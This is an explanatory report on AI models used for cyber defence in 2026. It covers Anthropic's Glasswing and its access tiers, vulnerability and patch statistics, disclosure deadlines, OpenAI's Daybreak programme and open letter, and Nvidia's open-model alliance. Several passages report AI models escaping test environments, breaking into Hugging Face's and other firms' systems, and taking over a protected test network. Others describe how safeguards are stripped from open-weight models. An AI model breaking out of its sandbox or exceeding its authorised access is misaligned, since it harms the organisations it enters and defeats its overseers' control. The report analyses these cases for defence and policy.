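Anthropic's public models block most security work because a request to test a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Restricted access got round this problem, but only for 200 organisations, a small share of those that need to defend themselves. In August Anthropic began to offer Mythos's results without direct use of the model. People who can type requests to the model can try to steer it towards an attack, while users of a repair tool with Mythos running in the background receive only suggested patches, which are harder to misuse. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its product for scanning customers' code, and began working with security vendors to build the model into their products.

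On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had let vetted security teams use its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. The merged program has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions for each.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Also authorised attacks on systems to test them, and writing exploits | Also authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
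| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login, frequent replacement of access keys | Also background checks and company-controlled devices | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, while Anthropic alone decides on applications for the other tiers. It can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Most members must let Anthropic store their data so it can monitor for misuse. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models on clients' systems, and the clients may not query the models themselves.

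Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's test of what each tier blocks. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage attacks. Without membership, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

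The model succeeds at almost the same rate, 67.6%, with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic still blocks some actions in the Red Team tier, such as deploying ransomware, but the tier's safeguards made no measurable difference on this test. Protection against a dishonest member of this tier depends mainly on the background checks, the monitoring and the 75-user limit.

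Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for the models they already used. Yet Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for that tier, and that most infrastructure operators do not need it. A water company that joined Glasswing in June may therefore have more freedom to use the models than a similar company that applies today.

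In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might be best placed to run this work in the medium term. The October merger instead kept the work within Anthropic, but the published conditions are much clearer than those of the original Glasswing, and small organisations can now apply.

### What the partners found

Anthropic has published results for two sets of software, which reports often confuse. Glasswing's partners mainly search their own products and systems, while Anthropic scans open-source projects that others maintain.

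Anthropic published the first figures for partners in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* on 22 May 2026. By then, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, the web-traffic company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier.

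By October, the partners' total for April to July had grown to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, CNA reported. Anthropic's own scan of open-source software had found another 5,500 by then. More than 33,000 of the combined total, roughly a quarter, were rated high or critical.

The figure of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey that 33 organisations answered, about one in six members. They found about 3,900 flaws each on average, but they sorted their findings in different ways, so their counts may not be comparable. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater. Scaling from 33 organisations to 200 gives a factor of about six, so the estimate seems to assume that members who did not answer found nearly as much as those who did. That is generous, because companies with impressive results have more reason to answer, and most members had joined only in June, two months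 before the survey period ended.

Far less is known about repairs. Some reports in October gave a figure of more than 9,300 patches. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, printed it after the combined total of about 135,000 vulnerabilities and noted that the data came from 33 organisations. The patches probably come mostly from the partners in the survey, because Anthropic's open-source scan had led to only a few hundred. Fewer than half of the respondents reported how many flaws they had patched, often because the work was still under way, so dividing 9,300 by 135,000 (6.9%) does not give a repair rate.

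The true rate depends on how many of the flaws belonged to the organisations that did report patches, which Anthropic has not stated. If those organisations found half of the 129,000, they had fixed about one in seven, but if they found a tenth, they had fixed about seven in ten. The figure could reflect either a large backlog or quick repair. Mosk's finding that large firms with early access to Mythos kept up their usual speed makes quick repair more likely, at least for companies that own the code they search.

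### What Anthropic found in open-source software

Anthropic scans open-source projects with Mythos and its other models, then pays six outside security firms to check the results. A firm reproduces each problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, for example when a maintainer asks for everything at once. It publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

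| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without a check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had checked only about one candidate in six, and they had confirmed some 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported after a check. Some of those 4,100 were duplicates or flaws that maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic concedes that it had not yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacked the capacity.

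Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. For each one it publishes a hash, a code calculated from the finding's details. Changing one word of the details would produce a completely different hash. When the embargo ends, Anthropic publishes the details, and outsiders can recalculate the hash to confirm that they are unchanged. This is a sensible way to commit to secret findings, although it cannot show that a finding is a real vulnerability.

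Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, uses the ledger to question Glasswing's results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers are using, so it benefits if customers believe that a long list of AI findings needs expert sorting. But Garrity's counts come from public records that others can check. The November ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that of the remaining 5,276 entries, 4,866 had gone to maintainers and awaited a fix, 193 had not yet gone out, and 217 were marked as fixed.

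The same scan gives very different repair rates depending on what one divides by.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed, out of 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 marked fixed, out of 5,276 real, unique flaws in the ledger | 4.1% |
| 629 patched on the dashboard, out of 5,087 reported | 12.4% |

The 0.6% is a poor measure of repair because maintainers did not know about most of the candidates. The 4.1% is a better measure but probably too low. The 5,276 reports, which Poireault describes as validated, include thousands that no human had checked, and some of those will be false. Many of the 5,276 were also recent, since Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between early September and early November.

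The ledger's count of fixes also looks incomplete. Anthropic's dashboard listed nearly three times as many patches on the same day. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, with 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger without enough human review. A delay in publication could explain part of the gap, because Anthropic normally holds back details for a time after a patch. VulnCheck's search of public records found 442 CVEs that it could credit to Anthropic, which also suggests that the ledger's 217 is too low.

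A fairer test would follow the older reports. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities by 22 May, according to a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). Even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for those vulnerabilities, about 60% of the vulnerabilities would still have had no recorded fix more than five months later. The real share could be somewhat lower, because some of the 1,596 were duplicates and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but the backlog would still be large.

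The dashboard and ledger cover Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects, so these rates don't describe repair inside partner firms such as Microsoft or Cisco. VulnCheck's 217 fixes and the partners' 129,000 findings are therefore almost entirely unrelated. Garrity's headline attributes the backlog to Glasswing as a whole, but the data show it only for open-source software.

Garrity also points out that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVEs. This could mean either that Mythos had mostly found flaws no attacker would bother with, or that maintainers had patched dangerous flaws before attackers found them, which is the purpose of the programme.

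### What reached the maintainers

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms checked were real. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, found that only about a quarter of the 25 Anthropic reports he had settled by early November were vulnerabilities. He had reviewed 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine awaited a decision. An earlier batch of five contained one vulnerability.

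Both sets of figures can be accurate because the firms and the maintainers ask different questions. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A real bug may lie in code that an attacker cannot reach, or fall outside what the project promises to protect against. Stenberg has to decide whether a bug endangers curl's users, and a firm that checks findings for hundreds of projects will know much less about that risk.

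The same difference appears in severity ratings. Among findings in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In May, outside firms confirmed 62.4% of the findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. An inflated rating wastes a small team's time by pushing the wrong bug to the front of the queue.

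Duplicates added to maintainers' work. In Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and the number of duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic also had to lower its total of reported flaws in November after finding that many were repeats, so some maintainers had evidently been sorting through several reports of one problem. Garrity interprets the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Better evidence for that worry is that the ledger contained 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

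By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic acknowledged in its May update that Mythos was adding to an overloaded system. It also reported that companies using Claude Security, which runs on a weaker public model, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. The companies were fixing their own code, whereas the maintainers, often volunteers, were handling reports from outside.

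On 8 October, Anthropic said that it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". To ease the shortage of reviewers, it then launched the OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project and emails the findings straight to its maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that maintainers apply to join and can leave at any time. They tell the scanner what to test, which inputs an attacker could control and how to rate severity. These instructions should reduce the kind of error that Stenberg saw.

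In a trial of an early version, professional testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. They judged 85 ready to report, found 11 to be real but already known or duplicates, and rejected one. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better, and that engineers can confirm a report immediately when it includes an exploit.

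OpenSSL has paid staff and extensive experience with security reports, so Arapov's view may not apply to smaller projects. Anthropic says the scanner is for teams that already keep up with their verified reports and can take on more. It removes a delay for those teams but does little for projects that are already behind.

### A 30-day deadline

On 16 November, Anthropic announced that it would shorten the time it gives maintainers to fix a flaw before publishing it, from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already using stays at seven days. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, instead of 45.

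According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed that fixes move at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and that "neither assumption holds today". Secrecy therefore protects users less than it used to, and users who know about a flaw can at least switch off the affected feature or block access to it. The three separate reports of the PHP flaw within six weeks support this argument, as do the 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched.

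The objection to a shorter deadline is that it does not give maintainers more hours to work on patches. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos at two weeks, which would fit within a 30-day deadline, but that average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. Where reports are queued, a shorter deadline makes more flaws public before a patch exists, and many small organisations will not know how to protect themselves in the meantime. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit, so even the longer deadline had been too short for some projects.

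Anthropic's new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, commits the company to agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. Anthropic may also give a maintainer who is making progress 14 more days, and it will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. The deadline will drop from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

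The deadline will also apply only to findings that a human has reviewed. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 63% of them without an outside check. If that proportion holds, most reports will have no deadline unless Anthropic later confirms the findings.

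## The August 2026 open letter and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which its rival Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations signed. The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months and that defenders had limited time to prepare.

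The signatories form a very loose alliance, with no governing body and no duties. An organisation joins by filling in a form on OpenAI's website, and OpenAI decides whether to list its name. The list passed 150 names within a week. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) mentions Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Citigroup, Mastercard and Visa, as well as the rivals CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The trade publication Professional Security adds the insurer Zurich and the accounting firm KPMG. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, also signed, although OpenAI's models had broken into its systems during a test in July.

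Some recent evidence supported the warning. On 18 August three US agencies reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery in water plants and factories. This shows that attackers use AI to prepare attacks on infrastructure, but not how often. CrowdStrike also found that in the first half of 2026 attackers adopted 88% of newly public sample exploits within 48 hours. Without a figure for earlier years, this does not show whether AI has made attackers faster.

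### What the signatories asked for

The letter contains requests to four groups, and the signatories belong to three of them.

| Addressed to | Main requests | What this would mean for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence as urgent, fix the worst weaknesses first, demand safer products | Repairs at their own expense, but more customers for those that sell security or AI |
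| Security and technology companies | Test defences against frontier models, help infrastructure operators install tools and check fixes, share threat intelligence | Staff time, and sharing information that some of them sell |
| Governments | Pay to defend essential services, expand trusted access programmes, impose costs on attackers | Mostly new customers and public money |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, and make AI agents traceable | Money, computing power and staff |

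The requests to AI companies would be the most expensive to follow literally. But the signatories promised no money and set no deadlines, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. The letter's text confirms this, and no signatory takes responsibility in it for a particular task. Axios also listed a request that AI companies give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. The text on OpenAI's website has no such request, so Axios may have taken it from an earlier draft.

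The letter asks security vendors to measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks "and whether fixes work". This would cost little money but could embarrass the vendors. The results Palo Alto published a month after signing still left out repairs.

The signatories did not ask AI developers to delay or limit the release of more capable models, or ask governments for new rules, either of which would have restricted the companies that signed.

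The letter is not legally binding, but it could matter in court. After a data breach, a company may have to show that it had taken "reasonable safeguards", and a commentary in the National Law Review argues that the letter points to a rising standard for what counts as reasonable. A lawyer could then quote the letter against a company that had ignored its warning, perhaps even a company that had signed it.

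### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI already ran a programme of the kind that the letter asks governments to help expand. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. According to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards, like Anthropic's, could not reliably tell defenders from attackers and blocked some legitimate work. Under the programme, people could get fewer refusals by proving their identity. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join a smaller, invitation-only group.

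OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for using its models to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as the first recipients. Calif later helped find the PHP vulnerabilities. By August OpenAI put its credits and direct support for open-source security at $17 million, which may include some of the original $10 million. This support includes Patch the Planet, a project with Trail of Bits in which experts check the models' findings and help maintainers test patches. The project covered only 41 open-source projects at that point, but it supplies labour for repairs as well as more reports of flaws.

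On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and released a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work (OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026)). Early members included large banks, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, the name it now uses for the programme, and in August it added two tiers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, about ten times Glasswing's membership. In November OpenAI described the tiers as follows:

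| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Permitted work | Sorting and confirming flaws, analysing malware, checking patches | Also authorised attacks on systems to test them, and writing exploits |
| Models with fewer refusals | General models up to GPT-6 Sol | Also the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Specialised cyber models | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
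| Conditions | For individuals: a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or offer it to their own customers. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee approval.

The Blue tier's looser treatment does not cover the strongest models. Blue members can use GPT-6 Astra to review and patch code, but they get the same refusals as the public. OpenAI has reason to be cautious. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability. Astra was also one of the two models that took over AISI's well-protected test network. OpenAI says it is working to extend the looser treatment of Astra to Blue. Until then, a small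 organisation that qualifies only for Blue gets less help than a bank with Red, though the bank probably needs it less.

Individual members also have little recourse if OpenAI reverses an approval. Around 19 August, about a week before the letter, several of them lost access to Daybreak Blue. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one member wrote that support staff had blamed a technical fault and advised reapplying. The member reapplied and was ruled ineligible, and staff said they could not restore the earlier approval. Two others described similar problems.

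OpenAI later explained that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised for "our error". The wording suggests that the process had let in people whom OpenAI had not properly checked, in which case removing them was defensible. But some may have been legitimate defenders, and OpenAI allows no appeal against a failed verification. It has not published how many people were affected, though the staff told the first member that the number was limited.

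### What followed the letter

A week after the letter, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations with few resources, including water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. The programme will start in the United States. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced it to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

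OpenAI presented the $1 billion programme as its answer to the letter, but the programme must have taken longer than a week to prepare, since partners had more than 35 products and services ready on the same day. The letter was therefore probably in part the opening of a launch OpenAI had already planned, and the company might well have spent the money without the letter.

Like Anthropic's credits, the $1 billion is worth less than the same sum in cash. It consists of product credits and subsidised access, according to *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026). OpenAI wants recipients to use the full amount within six months. If 10,000 organisations shared it equally, each would have to use $100,000 in that time, which is a lot for a water company with no programmers. The application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, does not guarantee that applicants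 will receive anything, or when.

Training may therefore matter more than credits, and the Center for Internet Security is testing this. The Center is an American non-profit that publishes security standards and runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments. It signed the letter, and on 3 September it announced a pilot with OpenAI. State, local and tribal governments and infrastructure operators of different sizes will use OpenAI's models to find weaknesses, confirm that they are real and decide which to fix first. OpenAI will provide access, guided training and practical help with repairs.

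The Center for Internet Security (2026) promised to publish guidance and lessons from the pilot, which could help governments that do not take part. It did not give the number of participants, a budget or an end date, and neither partner appears to have published results by early December. The Center wants to learn whether AI helps small public bodies at all. If it does, OpenAI would gain a large group of potential customers.

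OpenAI cited the letter again on 10 September, when it announced an agreement with the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offers federal, state, local and tribal governments free ChatGPT licences and half-price usage until the end of 2028. Every verified government body will also qualify for Daybreak Blue at half price, though Red stays at the full commercial price. The offer meets the letter's request to give local governments defensive AI, and makes about 23 million public employees eligible for ChatGPT, which has many uses besides security.

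The clearest evidence of repairs comes from Europe. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which OpenAI published in November, reports that ENISA used the company's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used by EU institutions, all of which now have fixes. CERT Polska, a Polish team that responds to cyber attacks, used the models to help find six more in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped attacks it had seen in practice. Ten vulnerabilities is a tiny number compared with Glasswing's 129,000, but the public can see that these ten have fixes. In both cases a government agency with expert staff did the work, and OpenAI did not connect either result to the letter.

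ENISA and the EU's own incident team also reviewed 27 software projects using AI models from several developers. Maintainers judged 88 of the findings and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. As with Anthropic's reports to curl, the confirmed findings may include bugs that put no user at risk.

The letter's effect on other signatories is harder to identify. Anthropic widened access to its models in October, but this continued work it had begun in April. TechInformed reported that the password manager 1Password responded by pointing to the connections it already offered between its product and AI agents.

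### The objection that the developers create the danger

John Gallagher, a vice president at Viakoo, which sells security for industrial and internet-connected devices, told SiliconANGLE that he agreed with the technical warning. But he said a developer releasing ever more capable models while predicting disaster looked "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". AJ Thompson of the IT services firm Northdoor made a similar complaint to Professional Security. Most of the security vendors that signed also sell AI products for defence, so they also gain if the warning persuades people to buy.

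Brockman gives OpenAI's side in his August essay, *The Defender's Window*. He argues that developers around the world are building models that can automate attacks, and that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best. He concludes that attackers would soon have similar tools even if OpenAI withheld its own from defenders. AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag supports his claim about open-weight models.

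It is a good argument for giving defenders access, but it does not address the complaint about the pace of development. If open-weight models follow the frontier at a fairly steady distance, the companies that advance the frontier also help determine how soon attackers reach each new level. OpenAI could reply that its competitors would go ahead without it. Even so, it is fair to ask how far to trust OpenAI's judgement of its own models, since Brockman admits that the company underestimated their real-world cyber abilities. At the end of July, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved the work to other teams, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, which found no proof that the two events were connected.

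Gallagher also objects that fixes in industrial systems come at a "glacial" pace, while the signatories believe AI gives defenders a chance to clear years of accumulated weaknesses. The letter partly allows for this by advising operators who cannot patch a system to protect it in some other way. Brockman gives the example of asking ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. This is a much easier case than a power plant, because Brockman owns the site and little would have happened if it had gone offline.

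## The Open Secure AI Alliance led by Nvidia

The Open Secure AI Alliance promotes open-weight models that defenders can run without anyone's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, each decide who may use their strongest models for security work. The American chipmaker Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026 with 36 other companies and foundations, including Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Eight days later it had more than 120 members, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

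The members share open tools for protecting software and AI agents, systems that let a model take actions such as running commands. They also want governments to leave open-weight models largely unrestricted. Three days before the launch, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting such models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed it over the weekend and Anthropic did not. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not join the alliance. According to The Stack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out because he feared that attackers would turn open-weight models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models.

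At the time, Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, later said the company was trying to "get ahead of the conversation" about new laws, as Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported.

### The argument for open models

The alliance's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI tools, but their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, this let it examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the break-in.

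This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse, but it is less clear that the model has to be open. OpenAI already offered vetted defenders fewer refusals in July, so Hugging Face might have avoided the problem by enrolling beforehand. But few companies enrol before they need to, and even Anthropic's current target of deciding within two days is too slow during an attack. OpenAI also withdrew some members' access in August, by mistake or after a mistake, which nobody can do with a model that a company has already downloaded.

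Nvidia concludes from this case that defenders in general need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own infrastructure. Of these three needs, the last has the strongest support. Records of an attack can contain passwords and customers' data, which a local model keeps inside the company. Running a model locally also protects against political interruptions like the export-control order that cut off Mythos 5 in June. However, Hugging Face is an AI company with the necessary hardware and staff. A small water company would probably have to rent an open model from a cloud provider, and so would still depend on a supplier.

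Adapting a model can be useful for narrow, repetitive tasks. CrowdStrike is training Nemotron Nano, a small Nvidia model, to write the queries that investigators use to search security logs. In CrowdStrike's internal tests, the model wrote them with 96% accuracy. The company also reported that a specialised version sorted security alerts better than much larger models.

The argument that open models are safer because anyone can inspect them is weaker. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) compares open models with open-source software, which became trusted because anyone could examine it. The foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, was a founding member of the alliance. But a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them for flaws as a programmer reads code. Developers who release the weights may also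 withhold the training data and code, as The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance* points out. Outsiders can still test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, and Nvidia helps them by publishing datasets and training methods for its own models.

Nvidia concludes that regulators should treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It also wants companies and governments to pay for shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools. The conclusion about regulation follows only if open models help defenders more than they help attackers.

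### What attackers gain

Attackers can download the same models and remove their safeguards. In April, researchers from the US Department of Homeland Security showed members of Congress models without safeguards. These models readily answered dangerous requests that commercial models refuse. Bluhm (2026), who works for a company that sells AI security, notes that specialists had known about the technique for some time.

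Nvidia acknowledges the risk but says it is "not unique to open systems", and that keeping weights secret does not stop determined attackers. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument, since the models responsible were closed. But the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block accounts and fix a faulty safeguard for everyone at once. The Linux Foundation concedes that no single developer controls released weights and that modified versions can be hard to trace. Misuse is therefore much harder to stop with an open model.

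Nvidia proposes four remedies, which are strong safeguards, rules against misuse, rigorous evaluation and fast repair. Attackers can remove the safeguards and ignore the rules. The remaining remedies are evaluation before release, which might keep the most dangerous models private, and fast repair, where defenders are weakest.

The alliance has the better argument about models that are already public. An American restriction on GLM 5.3, for example, would force law-abiding defenders to stop using it but would not take it away from criminals who have a copy. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, which also comes from a Chinese developer, so a broad ban on Chinese models could have prevented that use.

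The release of a future, more capable model is harder to judge. Hospitals and volunteer projects are slow to fix software flaws, and attackers would have the model on the day of its release. Immediate open release would remove the head start of a few months that restricted access gives defenders.

The two sides may be closer than their statements suggest. Nvidia objects to "blanket restrictions", but the compulsory pre-release test Amodei proposes would not necessarily be one. They would still have to agree on what happens when an open model fails the test, which Nvidia's launch statement does not address.

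### What members contributed

Nvidia's announcements list dozens of contributions, mostly software that controls or monitors AI agents.

| Member | Contribution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | NOOA, a research framework | Makes agents easier to test and trace |
| Microsoft | MDASH | Directs several AI agents to find software flaws and prove they are real |
| IBM and Red Hat | Lightwell | Supplies digitally signed patches |
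| HPE | Work on SPIFFE/SPIRE | Lets agents and services prove their identity |
| Amazon | Cedar | Sets rules for what an agent may do |
| Palo Alto Networks | Agent Guard and Agent Watch | Help developers apply identity safeguards, such as safe handling of passwords |
| Uber | Parts of its ADR system | Reconstructs what an agent did and why |

Some of this work is older than the alliance. Amazon released Cedar in 2023, and Hugging Face's contribution, a safe file format for model weights, went to another foundation. A shared catalogue may help defenders find such tools, but it does not show how many were created because of the alliance. CrowdStrike's Nemotron work, which Nvidia also lists, improves search in one of CrowdStrike's own commercial products.

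Most of the tools protect AI agents, so they do little for an organisation that is behind on ordinary patches. Those aimed at ordinary software mostly look for flaws. The exceptions are Lightwell and a tool from Visa that also supports repair. Many of the tools can also work with closed models, so they are weak evidence for the policy argument about open weights.

### A reporting system for AI incidents

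The alliance's most distinctive project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed system for learning from incidents in which AI agents cause or nearly cause harm. Members published a draft on 4 August and asked for comments. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters.

SAFE's members would have to report when one of their AI systems enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it should not. Believing that the target was a simulation would not remove the duty to report. Members would preserve the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, then follow a timetable:

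- tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of data;
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish preliminary facts within 30 days, where security and legal limits allow;
- report on repairs within 90 days.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across these reports and publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings to prevent them. This could be more useful than another collection of tools, because companies usually investigate such incidents privately.

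The drafters modelled SAFE on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety. Pilots have a strong reason to use that system, since the US aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) points out that SAFE offers no comparable legal protection. If a company reports an incident, its report might be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

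SAFE would also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers it most needs. Both companies' models had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems, and Cybersecurity Dive notes that neither company belongs to the alliance. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", so nobody could compel a company to report. SAFE was still a proposal in September.

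### Akrites and the Open Source Security Foundation

Nvidia says the alliance builds on two older organizations at the Linux Foundation. One of them, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), was founded in 2020. It develops security tools, publishes good practice and trains developers. In May 2026, it released a guide to writing secure code in Python.

Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June, handles individual flaws. Companies that scan the same open-source library may report the same flaw in different words, and some also write conflicting patches. Akrites gives them a shared response team and a single disclosure process. The team is meant to confirm a flaw, prepare a fix with the maintainer and help operators of critical infrastructure install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. Pat Opet, head of security at the bank JPMorganChase, a founding member,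 wants to measure success "in patch deployment, not patch publication". Deployment is a better measure than the counts of findings that most vendors publish.

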